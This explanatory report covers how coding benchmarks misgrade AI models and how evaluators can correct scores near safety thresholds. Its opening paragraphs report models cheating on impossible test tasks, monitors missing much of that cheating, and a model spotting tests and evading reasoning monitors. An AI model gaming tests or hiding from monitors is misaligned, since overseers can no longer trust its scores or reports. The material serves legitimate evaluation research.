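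On puzzles with conflicting answers, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. Stricter instructions did not significantly change scores on the original puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting answers, giving GPT-5 a way to end the run and ask for human help cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

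An evaluator could mix a few impossible tasks into a capability test and, if the model passes any of them, audit all of its passes. If the model passes none of 30 impossible tasks, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would cheat successfully on fewer than 10% of similar tasks. Passes on impossible tasks are also known cases of cheating, so evaluators can use them to test monitors. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is more complex. The SWE-bench rates are much lower than the 95% METR measured on its own collection of examples, which is a strong reason to doubt scores that depend on a monitor finding every cheat.

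Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The startup Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may partly reflect an ability to recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. When METR evaluated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it was somewhat reassured by how openly that model misbehaved. It said it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

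## Repairing tests without creating the opposite error

A solution gets credit only if it passes every required test. For a fixed set of solutions, adding a test can therefore only lower the number that pass, and some of the solutions it rejects may be correct. Loosening a test can only raise the number, and may accept wrong solutions along with correct ones.

Suppose a model correctly solves 60 tasks out of 100, and the tests also accept 15 of its 40 wrong solutions, so it scores 75. An evaluator adds tests that reject 12 of those 15, but also reject 9 correct solutions. The score falls to 54. The suite now produces 12 wrong verdicts instead of 15, and the score is closer to the model's true ability. But if models become dangerous when they can solve 60 tasks, and the pass mark is also 60, the repair causes the evaluator to miss that this model has crossed the threshold.

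An evaluator can reduce both false passes and false failures by replacing a test with a more accurate one. To do this, the evaluator has to find a test that fails wrong solutions and passes every correct one, including those that look nothing like the reference patch.

### How SWE-ABS tightens tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at about $2.50 per task. GPT-5 received the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and wrote new tests for unusual inputs. It then checked the new tests for requirements that came from the reference patch rather than the issue, such as a fixed order of results. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a new test required an error message to match word for word. GPT-5 rewrote the test to check only for a few key words and the relevant column names. The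 reference patch still had to pass the rewritten tests.

Next, a program traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes more tests for any of these lines that the existing tests do not run.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so GPT-5 then alters the reference patch to produce up to two versions per task that are subtly wrong but still pass the tests. In another Astropy task, the software had to recognise the word "NO" in any mix of capital and lowercase letters. One altered patch recognised only "NO" and "no", and it passed because no test included "No".

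Three AI models vote on whether each altered patch is wrong or equivalent to the reference patch. GPT-5 adds a test to reject any wrong patch that passes and loosens any test that fails an equivalent patch.

The loosening step is limited because GPT-5 is instructed to write only wrong patches, so it produces an equivalent one only by mistake. In Yu and colleagues' example, the altered patch differed from the reference patch only in lacking a comment. A patch that similar cannot reveal that a test rejects correct solutions that take a different approach.

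### What the stricter tests rejected

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), while the earlier UTBoost tests rejected 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. Asking GPT-5 for more tests accounted for about 10 points of that average drop, covering untested lines for one more, and the altered patches for about three. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the average score fell by 16.5 points.

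The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the reference patch. In one task, pytest 7205, the testing tool pytest crashed under a strict setting when it tried to display a value stored as raw bytes. The programmers fixed this with an existing function that displays values safely, and set it to limit the text to 42 characters. Nothing in the issue required that limit, and the function's default is 240. But one new test required the displayed text to be no longer than 42 characters, and another checked for "0x", which appears when Python prints a memory address. A patch that displayed the value safely in another format would fail.

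Yu and colleagues revised or removed these checks before calculating the results above. Even so, the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or about 9.5 rejected patches per task, compared with 3.8 for the other tasks. The original tests for these tasks may have been especially weak, or the revised tests may still be too strict.

Whether a test is too strict is partly a matter of judgement. In one Django task, the model had to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches did not, but they passed the original test because its password was already text. The new test uses a numeric password. Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong, but they don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue, so another reviewer might call the new test unfair.

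They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. The most common types were faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). They had no category for a correct patch, so this check does not show how many rejections were mistaken.

SWE-ABS retested only patches that had already passed, so it could not restore correct patches that the original tests had rejected. An evaluator who used this method alone would remove false passes, keep the old false failures and probably add new ones. The model's score could not rise, and any drop would make the evaluator more likely to miss a threshold crossing.

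### Writing tests for each solution

An alternative is to wait for a solution and then look for its faults. In *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent breaks each task description into separate requirements and examines a passing patch for untested code, signs of cheating and other defects. When the agent suspects a fault, it writes a test that the reference patch passes and the model's patch fails. A second agent checks that the description requires the tested behaviour, without inferring requirements from the reference patch.

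Task descriptions often leave requirements unstated. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, TestJack treats this as a flaw in the description and does not reject a patch for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a requirement they understand, since training that rewards passing tests does not reward untested behaviour. The rule also makes the verdict on one model depend on which other models are compared, which is awkward for a safety decision.

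TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%):

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Passing solutions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past fixes | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Past fixes | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | Written by contributors | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | Written by experts | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |

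The rate for SWE-bench Verified is well below the 19.8% that SWE-ABS rejected. The two studies graded patches from different models, but TestJack's requirement of a basis in the description may explain part of the gap.

A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few solutions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it cost 85% less and rejected 72% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. However, the full audit had rejected only 49% of the 1,863 solutions that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague descriptions. They also ran SWE-ABS on the same solutions. It rejected 248, and the full audit had rejected 50% of those. The full audit can be wrong too, but these results are a reason not to trust a new test just because the reference patch passes it and one bad patch fails it.

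Like SWE-ABS, TestJack re-examines only passes. Yao and colleagues assume that the official tests never require more than the description does, but OpenAI's audits found that they do for many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

### Checking the effect instead of the fix

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted both false passes and false failures on the same solutions. In its tasks, a model writes a software feature that once had a security hole, but isn't told about the hole. The paper compared the software maintainers' security tests with tests generated by AI agents.

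One agent reads the public record of the vulnerability, without seeing the code, and lists what attackers must not be able to achieve and the ways they might try. A second agent writes tests that try each attack and check that it has no effect. Wang and colleagues keep the tests only if they run without errors on both the historical vulnerable code and the fixed code, and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

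| Wrong verdict | Human-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solution rejected (of 635) | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solution accepted (of 1,815) | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |

Wang and colleagues call the rejection of a secure solution a "false positive" because a failed security test signals a vulnerability. Yu and colleagues use the same term for a wrong patch that passes. Here, the 106 secure solutions that the human-written tests rejected are false failures, and the 30 vulnerable ones they accepted are false passes.

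The generated tests produced far fewer false failures than the human-written tests and about as many false passes. Of the 106 secure solutions that the human-written tests rejected, 68 failed because the tests required some detail of the historical fix. For example, the machine learning library Keras had a hole that let a downloaded model file run hidden code. The maintainers' test required an error containing the phrase "arbitrary code execution", so it rejected one solution that blocked the file with a different message and another that loaded the file without letting its code run. Both solutions passed the generated test, which planted code in a file and checked whether the code ran.

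Testing the effect can also make a test stricter where it needs to be. The error-monitoring service Sentry had a vulnerability that let an attacker link a new login to somebody else's account. The maintainers' test tried the attack only while logged out. Four solutions blocked that attack but let any logged-in user take over another person's account. They passed the maintainers' test but failed the generated tests, which also tried the attack while logged in as a user other than the victim.

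These counts leave out any mistake that both sets of tests made, because Wang and colleagues accepted the verdict whenever the two sets agreed. They agreed on 2,271 of 2,450 solutions. An AI judge settled the other 179 by attacking the solutions, and the researchers checked 33 of its rulings and overturned two. All the solutions came from two models. The improvement may be smaller for general programming tests, because an attack's effect is easier to define than everything an ordinary feature should do.

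### Other repairs and their costs

An evaluator can discard doubtful tasks, as OpenAI did to make SWE-bench Verified. This avoids writing new tests, but it does not correct false passes on the remaining tasks, and it makes the score less precise. If an evaluator discarded the same share as OpenAI, 68.3%, from a 500-task test, the standard error for a model that solves half the tasks would rise from about 2.2 to 4.0 percentage points.

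Rewriting an unclear description keeps the task in the benchmark. In one DeepSWE task, the model had to read a format and a file name separated by a colon, but the description did not explain what to do if the file name also contained a colon. One extra sentence would fix this. But added detail can give away part of the solution. Naming all three faults in sympy 18199 would make its tests fair, but the model would no longer have to find two of them itself. After any rewrite, the evaluator must run every model again, because the old solutions were written for a different description.

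End-to-end tests run the finished program as a user would, without calling its internal parts. For pylint 4551, such a test could draw a diagram and check that the types appear, whatever the model had named its functions. These tests are slower and need more of the surrounding system to work. Evaluators sometimes replace part of that system with a fake, which can hide a fault. Six vulnerable solutions passed AuraForge's generated tests because the tests had replaced the vulnerable step with a fake.

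Human graders can recognise a valid design that the test writers didn't anticipate. But they often disagree about the same patch, and the evaluator has to pay them again for every new model, so it makes sense to reserve them for random samples and disputed verdicts.

Writing new tasks avoids tests inherited from somebody else's fix, and keeping the tasks private also reduces contamination, but the new tests can still be weak. DeepSWE's handwritten tests were meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour, yet TestJack rejected 43.5% of the solutions that passed them. In one task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another without opening it. A model passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

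### A procedure for tests that gate a decision

Before using a repaired suite to grade a new model, an evaluator should try it on solutions already known to be correct or wrong. The reference patch alone is not enough. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 differed from the programmers' own code and some changed a different part of the program. A reasonable procedure would be:

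1. List what each task description requires, and tie every test to an item on the list.
2. Collect several correct solutions that work in different ways, and have experts confirm them. Collect several wrong ones too, including altered reference patches and model solutions that passed by mistake or by cheating.
3. Set some of both groups aside. Use the others to loosen overly strict tests, then to add tests for the faults that still get through.
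4. Run the finished suite several times on the solutions set aside. Report the share of correct solutions it rejects and the share of wrong solutions it accepts, with the number of solutions behind each figure.
5. Grade earlier models again, including the solutions that failed the old tests, and set a new pass mark.

The evaluator needs both error rates because a suite that rejects every solution has a false-pass rate of zero. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. If the suite rejects none of 10 correct solutions, its true false-failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The solutions should come from many different tasks, since one bad test can reject every correct solution to its task.

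The pass mark has to change with the tests. In SWE-ABS, all 30 agents scored at least 70.4% on the original tests, and none scored above 65.4% on the new ones. With a pass mark of 70%, every agent would have triggered an alert before the repair and none afterwards, although their patches were the same. Lowering the mark by the average fall of 14.6 points would be too crude, because individual scores fell by 10.6 to 18.4 points. The evaluator has to estimate again how often models above and below the capability threshold would reach each score. It should settle both the tests and the mark before grading the new model, so that nobody can choose the version that gives the more convenient answer.

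## Correcting a score and checking whether the decision changes

Even repaired tests give some wrong verdicts. An evaluator can have programmers check the model's solutions to estimate how many verdicts were wrong, then work out what the score should have been and whether the decision changes.

### A score that crosses the mark twice

Suppose a developer tests a model on 45 hard tasks, with a pass mark of 50%. The tests accept 20 of its solutions, a score of 44.4%, so the model falls short. Experienced programmers read the 25 rejected solutions and find that 5 are correct. Counting these gives 25 out of 45, or 55.6%, which is above the mark. They then read the 20 accepted solutions and find that 3 are wrong. Without those, the model has solved 22 out of 45, or 48.9%, and falls short again.

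| | Tests passed it | Tests failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Wrong solution | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 45 |

If the developer had stopped after reading the failures, it would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. If it had read only the passes, it would have calculated a score of 17 out of 45, or 37.8%, and concluded that the model was far below the threshold. Reading only failures can only raise a score, and reading only passes can only lower it, so either audit is biased however carefully the programmers work.

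Many published audits are one-sided. OpenAI's February 2026 audit started from tasks that o3 often failed, and SWE-ABS started from patches that had passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures by AI agents that operate browsers and desktop software. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had completed the task. The researchers acknowledge that their audit can't estimate how many recorded successes were false.

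A developer can't fix this by taking one error rate from OpenAI and the other from SWE-ABS, because OpenAI counted flawed tasks and SWE-ABS counted rejected patches. The way an audit selects its cases also affects which fault seems most common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks and found lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's engineers mostly named other faults, but they reviewed tasks flagged by a filter that relied partly on records of failed runs.

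### Two ways to correct a score

Programmers can read all 45 solutions in the example, but a larger test may require a sample. Let p be the measured pass rate, u the share of passes that are wrong, and v the share of failures that are right. The true rate t is then

t = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v.

The first term represents the correct passes, and the second represents the failures that should have passed. In the example, u is 3/20 and v is 5/25, so t is 0.444 × 0.85 + 0.556 × 0.20, or 48.9%. The evaluator should randomly select which passes and failures to read. If it reads only suspicious-looking passes, u will probably be too high.

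The programmers should also work without seeing the tests' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the automatic grader's verdict, which pulls them towards agreeing with it.

Another formula uses the error rates of the tests themselves. Let f be the share of correct solutions that the tests reject and a the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The measured pass rate combines correct solutions that pass with wrong ones that pass:

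p = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)a.

Solving for t gives

t = (p − a)/(1 − f − a).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to scores from AI models that grade other models' answers. In the 45-task example, the false-failure rate f is 5/22 and the false-pass rate a is 3/23, and the formula again gives 48.9%.

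The Rogan–Gladen correction lets an evaluator measure the error rates before the new model exists, using solutions that experts have already judged. But the result depends heavily on those rates. Suppose a model scores 42% against a pass mark of 50%:

| Correct solutions rejected (f) | Wrong solutions accepted (a) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 41.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 56.9% |

The false-pass rate (a) and the false-failure rate (f) add up to 35 percentage points in each row, yet the corrected score is below the threshold in the top row and above it in the bottom row. An evaluator who knows only the sum can't tell which correction is right. The errors cancel out when the model's true solve rate equals a/(a + f). In the top row that is 42.9%, so a measured score of 42% is nearly right. In the bottom row it is 14.3%, and any model that solves more than that gets a score that is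 too low.

The correction is unstable when the tests barely distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. If f + a equals 1, the tests pass correct and wrong solutions equally often, so the score carries no information about how many solutions are correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case when it works out how precise the correction is.

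Very small audits can also produce impossible results. The study of recommendation systems estimated one error rate on a film dataset from only three examples, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. An evaluator can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but the same kind of error could easily produce a plausible 48% or 52%.

### A published audit that gives an impossible score

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-Bench Pro for both false passes and false failures. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve chose 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each. An AI model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

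If those figures are a and f, a model that solved every task would score 76%. But OpenAI reported a pass rate of 80.3% for the best models on SWE-Bench Pro, which the Rogan–Gladen formula would correct to 106%. If the figures are instead u and v, shares of the passes and failures, the corrected score is 78.2%. Anyone who publishes such rates should therefore say what each is a percentage of.

The 106% could have other causes. The 30 tasks may be unrepresentative, or the AI judge may have called some wrong solutions correct. The best-scoring models may also have looked up or remembered the original fixes. Those fixes pass even overly strict tests, so the tests would then reject fewer of these models' correct solutions than Datacurve found for its ten configurations.

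### When error rates do not carry over to the next model

The shares u and v change with a model's ability even if the tests stay the same. Suppose the next model correctly solves 36 of the 45 tasks, or 80%, and the tests' error rates f and a stay the same. The model will get about 29 passes, a score of 64.4%. If the developer reuses the old u of 15% and v of 20%, the corrected score will be 61.9%, further from the true 80% than the uncorrected score. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the 80%.

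Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the tested model's true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy of the answers used to measure the grader's errors from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. They assumed that the grader's error rate on correct answers was the same in both sets, as was its error rate on wrong answers.

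*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when that assumption is false. Fiedler had AI judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better than Qwen at biology, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind, so a developer using that correction would have been confident that Gemma was worse.

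The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma, where 1 − f − a was about 0.09, than for Qwen, where it was about 0.38. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

Fiedler also tried prediction-powered inference. This method takes the share of correct answers in an audited sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's scores on the sample and on the whole test. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. He concludes that when a grader is this poor, evaluators should weaken their claims and not pick the method with the most favourable result.

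Coding tests follow fixed rules, so they may be more consistent than an AI judge, but their error rates can also vary by model. Strict tests will reject fewer correct solutions from a model that remembers the function names they require, and tests will accept more bad solutions from a model that cheats. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study that tried nine patch-checking methods on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool. Methods based on similarity or machine learning became less accurate, and some that ran the code rejected valid but complex changes. The review recommends retesting any checker before applying it to a new kind of patch.

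The estimated error rate also depends on what the auditor counts as wrong. Datacurve reported that DeepSWE's tests accepted only 0.3% of wrong solutions, but TestJack rejected 43.5% of the solutions that passed those tests. The different denominators can't explain such a large gap unless the models solved almost nothing, so the two audits must have applied very different standards, or one made many mistakes.

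Some audits construct bad solutions. *Veritas* (2026) found that 6 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a corrupted output. The tests for those tasks have gaps, but a real model may rarely submit anything similar, so 6 out of 66 can't be used as an estimate of *a*. Before relying on a corrected score, an evaluator should audit a sample of the new model's own solutions and use rates from older models only as a rough check.

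### Tasks that nobody could solve

Tasks that no solution could pass need different treatment. Suppose 10 of the 45 tasks in the original example were impossible, perhaps because the test environment lacked a necessary program. Dropping those 10 failures leaves 20 passes out of 35, or 57.1%, which puts the score above the pass mark without changing the verdict on any solution.

Before dropping a task as impossible, the evaluator should confirm that the reference patch fails or identify the requirement that a solver had no way of knowing, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. The evaluator should apply the same checks to tasks the model passed. Otherwise it may remove flawed tasks only where they lowered the score.

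Dropping the 10 tasks also assumes that the model would do as well on repaired versions of them as on the remaining tasks. If they were unusually difficult, 57.1% is too high. With the repaired tasks included, the score could be anywhere from 20 out of 45 (44.4%), if the model solved none of the 10, to 30 out of 45 (66.7%), if it solved all of them. Repairing the tasks and running the model on them again would determine the score.

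An evaluator who combines this step with an audit must avoid counting a task twice. Suppose the programmers again find 3 wrong solutions that passed and 5 correct solutions that failed. If the 5 correct solutions belong to the 35 remaining tasks, the score is 22 out of 35, or 62.9%. If they belong to the 10 dropped tasks, it is 17 out of 35, or 48.6%. Correcting the verdict and keeping the task is reasonable when programmers can tell from the description whether a solution is correct, as with an unfair function name. When they can't, as with contradictory instructions, dropping the task is better.

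Dong and colleagues counted these cases separately. Besides the 16 wrongly rejected runs, they found 7 broken tasks and 5 runs that they could not classify from the records. One broken task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery information. The proportions varied greatly by benchmark. They found no wrong failures among 24 runs on WorkArena, a test of office software, but 5 broken tasks among 23 runs on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, so an average across all five benchmarks would be a poor correction for either.

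### How many runs to audit

When an evaluator audits a random sample, the uncertainty in u and v carries over to the corrected score. If it reads n₁ passes and n₂ failures, the standard error from the audit is approximately

√[p²u(1 − u)/n₁ + (1 − p)²v(1 − v)/n₂].

Suppose a much larger test has the same pass rate and error rates as the 45-task example. The corrected score is again 48.9%, with these margins:

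| Passes read | Failures read | 95% margin from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | ±10.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±5.4 points |
| 400 | 400 | ±2.7 points |

The evaluator would have to read about 2,300 passes and 2,300 failures to distinguish a corrected score of 48.9% from a pass mark of 50%. If the corrected score were 30%, a few dozen of each would be enough. The evaluator can sensibly start with a small audit and extend it if the range for the corrected score includes the pass mark, using a stopping rule chosen in advance. With the rates in this example, reading about seven failures for every five passes gives the most precise estimate for a given audit size, because failures contribute more of the uncertainty.

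In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 audited answers narrow the interval to less than 10 points. That is too few for a model near a 50% pass mark. In their example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and the measured score is also 30%, so the corrected score is about zero and the interval can't extend below zero. By their formula, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would need about 640 audited answers, half of them correct, even with unlimited test questions.

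Having people grade a random sample, without using the tests, can be more precise than correcting the tests' score. For a model with 50% accuracy, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than hand grading the same number of answers only if the automated grader is right at least 85% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. Auditing samples of the new model's own passes and failures can be more precise than hand grading alone. In the larger version of the example, reading 100 passes and 100 failures gives a margin of ±5.4 points, compared with ±6.9 for reading 200 solutions without using the tests' verdicts.

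The uncertainty from an audit also affects comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the difference between two conditions in an interactive test of AI models, which reduces it from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The interval runs from −14.6 to +19.7 and includes zero, so it is unclear which condition scored higher. A developer checking whether one model has materially improved on another faces the same difficulty. The paper recommends a paired audit where possible, which for two models means reading their solutions to the same tasks.

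Ten runs of one task add less information than one run each of ten tasks, because they share the same tests. The evaluator should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks, along with all their runs.

Even a perfect audit cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. If the 45 tasks are a sample of the work that concerns the developer, 22 correct solutions are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 63%. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 385 tasks. If the pass mark applies only to these 45 tasks, this source of error disappears, though the model may still score differently on another run.

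Audits can be wrong too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used AI models to look for false passes on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, and confirmed each one by running code. Two of the researchers then independently checked 15 of these without seeing the audit's verdicts. One judged 10 of them to be wrong, and the other judged 12. In the 45-task example, one such audit mistake would change the result. If one of the 3 passes judged false is actually correct, the model has solved 23 tasks, or 51.1%, and is above the mark.

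### Which end of the range to use

The evaluator should therefore treat 48.9% as an estimate and check how far doubtful judgements could move it. Suppose the programmers are unsure about all eight verdicts they overturned, which were 3 passes and 5 failures. The score would be 17 out of 45 (37.8%) if all eight solutions are wrong, and 25 out of 45 (55.6%) if all eight are correct.

| What the developer wants to claim | End of the range to use | Result with a 50% pass mark |
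|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | High: 25/45 (55.6%) | The test does not support the claim |
| The model has crossed the threshold | Low: 17/45 (37.8%) | The test does not support the claim |

To rule out a crossing, the developer has to show that the model would fall short even if every doubtful verdict went in its favour. Using the low end of the score range for this would treat uncertainty about the tests as evidence of safety. To claim that the model has crossed, the developer should use the low end, because the claim should hold even if the doubtful solutions are wrong. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 25% to 69% if the tasks are treated as a sample of a larger body of work.

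Under the F/(F + M) rule, the developer may still have to act without proof that the model has crossed the threshold. But applying the rule requires the probability that it has, and 55.6% is only the share of tasks the model solved.

If the developer based the pass mark on earlier models' uncorrected scores, it has to audit those scores too before making the comparison. If it has already lowered the mark to allow for false failures, using the high end of the range may allow for the same uncertainty twice. The safest course is to record the raw score, the error rates with their sample sizes, and both ends of the range, so that a reviewer can see where the developer has allowed for error.

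## How developers decided when coding tests could not rule a threshold out

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic used a real test much like the 45-task example to judge new Claude models. The models' scores rose towards the pass mark but did not reach it, and the remaining gap became smaller than the likely grading error. Over the same period, Anthropic relied increasingly on its own research tasks and its staff's opinions, and later also on the speed of its research.

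### The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety released with them, describes the test. Anthropic took the SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers estimated would take an engineer more than an hour, and kept 42 that it considered valid. To pass, a model had to average more than 50% over ten runs.

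A score above the mark would have suggested that a model had reached Anthropic's checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. The checkpoint was a warning stage before AI R&D-4, the capability threshold for a model that could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the security standard of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft and misuse, and to understand better how more capable models could cause harm.

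In September 2025, Anthropic raised the number of tasks to 45 in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It kept those 45 tasks and the 50% mark in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

| Model | Tasks | Average solved | Score | Tasks short of 50% | Share of failures that would have to be correct to reach 50% |
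|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 42 | 15.4 | 36.7% | 5.6 | 21% |
| Opus 4 | 42 | 16.6 | 39.5% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Opus 4.1 | 42 | 18.4 | 43.8% | 2.6 | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 20.4 | 45.3% | 2.1 | 9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45 | 21 | 46.7% | 1.5 | 6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 21.7 | 48.2% | 0.8 | 3% |

The last column assumes that all the model's passes were correct. With the three extra tasks, Opus 4.1 could have scored from 40.9% to 47.6%, so Sonnet 4.5's 45.3% may not have been an improvement.

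### Whether grading errors could have changed the result

Sonnet 4.6 fell short of the mark by less than one task. METR's maintainers found a low rate of false failures, one acceptable patch among 27 issues, but even that rate would have put Sonnet 4.6 just over the mark if all its passes were correct. The gap could also be due to chance, since an average of ten runs on 45 tasks can have a standard error of about one task.

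Larger errors are plausible. Correcting for false failures at Aggarwal and Hu's upper bound, 33 to 60 tasks out of 500, would add three to five tasks to each model's score on a test of this size. That would put every model from Opus 4.1 onwards above the mark and, at the upper end, Opus 4 as well. Correcting for false passes would lower the scores. Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong patches inflated scores by 6.4 percentage points, which is about three tasks on this test.

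These rates come from other models and from the whole benchmark, so they only indicate how large an error to expect. OpenAI's audit found many flaws in the tasks that o3 often failed, which suggests that false failures may be more common in a subset of hard tasks. The published scores are not enough to tell whether Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 belonged above or below the mark. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were probably below it.

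Anthropic did not correct any of these scores for flawed tests. It called the tasks "valid" in most of the cards, but its descriptions of the test included no audit of the verdicts and no error rates. OpenAI did not publish its audit of the benchmark until February 2026, the month Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, but OpenAI's 2024 screening had already shown how often such tests are unfair.

Crossing the mark would have changed little after September 2025, when Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its models were "arguably" at the checkpoint already and that it had met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 with ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 also had them, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

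A missed crossing would have mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. But a miss would have required more than a fifth of the attempts marked as failures to be correct solutions. Sonnet 4 did cross the 20% mark on the other checkpoint test, removing near-duplicate lines from a file in 8 of 29 attempts (27.6%). Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning that models now did too well on it for it to rule anything out, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

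No documented release decision is known to have been wrong because of a grading error, but this is only weak reassurance. Anthropic's cards give totals for the hard subset without the individual solutions, so outsiders can't regrade them. And if nobody misused the ability, a developer that wrongly placed a model below a threshold might never find out.

### Research tasks built by Anthropic

To rule out AI R&D-4, Anthropic used two suites of its own tasks. In Suite 1, a model improves machine learning code, for example by speeding up a kernel (a small routine that does much of a program's heavy calculation). In Suite 2, it works on scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have done. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not do most of Suite 2 would not be an acceptable entry-level researcher, so a score below 0.6 would rule out the threshold. A higher score would call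 for closer scrutiny.

| Evidence | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel task, best speed-up | 100× | 73× | 109× | 252× |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual language, harder tests passed | 90% | 9% | 30% | 69% |
| Suite 2 score | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.514 | 0.604 |
| Staff who thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job | Half | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |

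By November 2025 Anthropic considered Suite 1 saturated or close to it, and no longer useful for ruling out the threshold.

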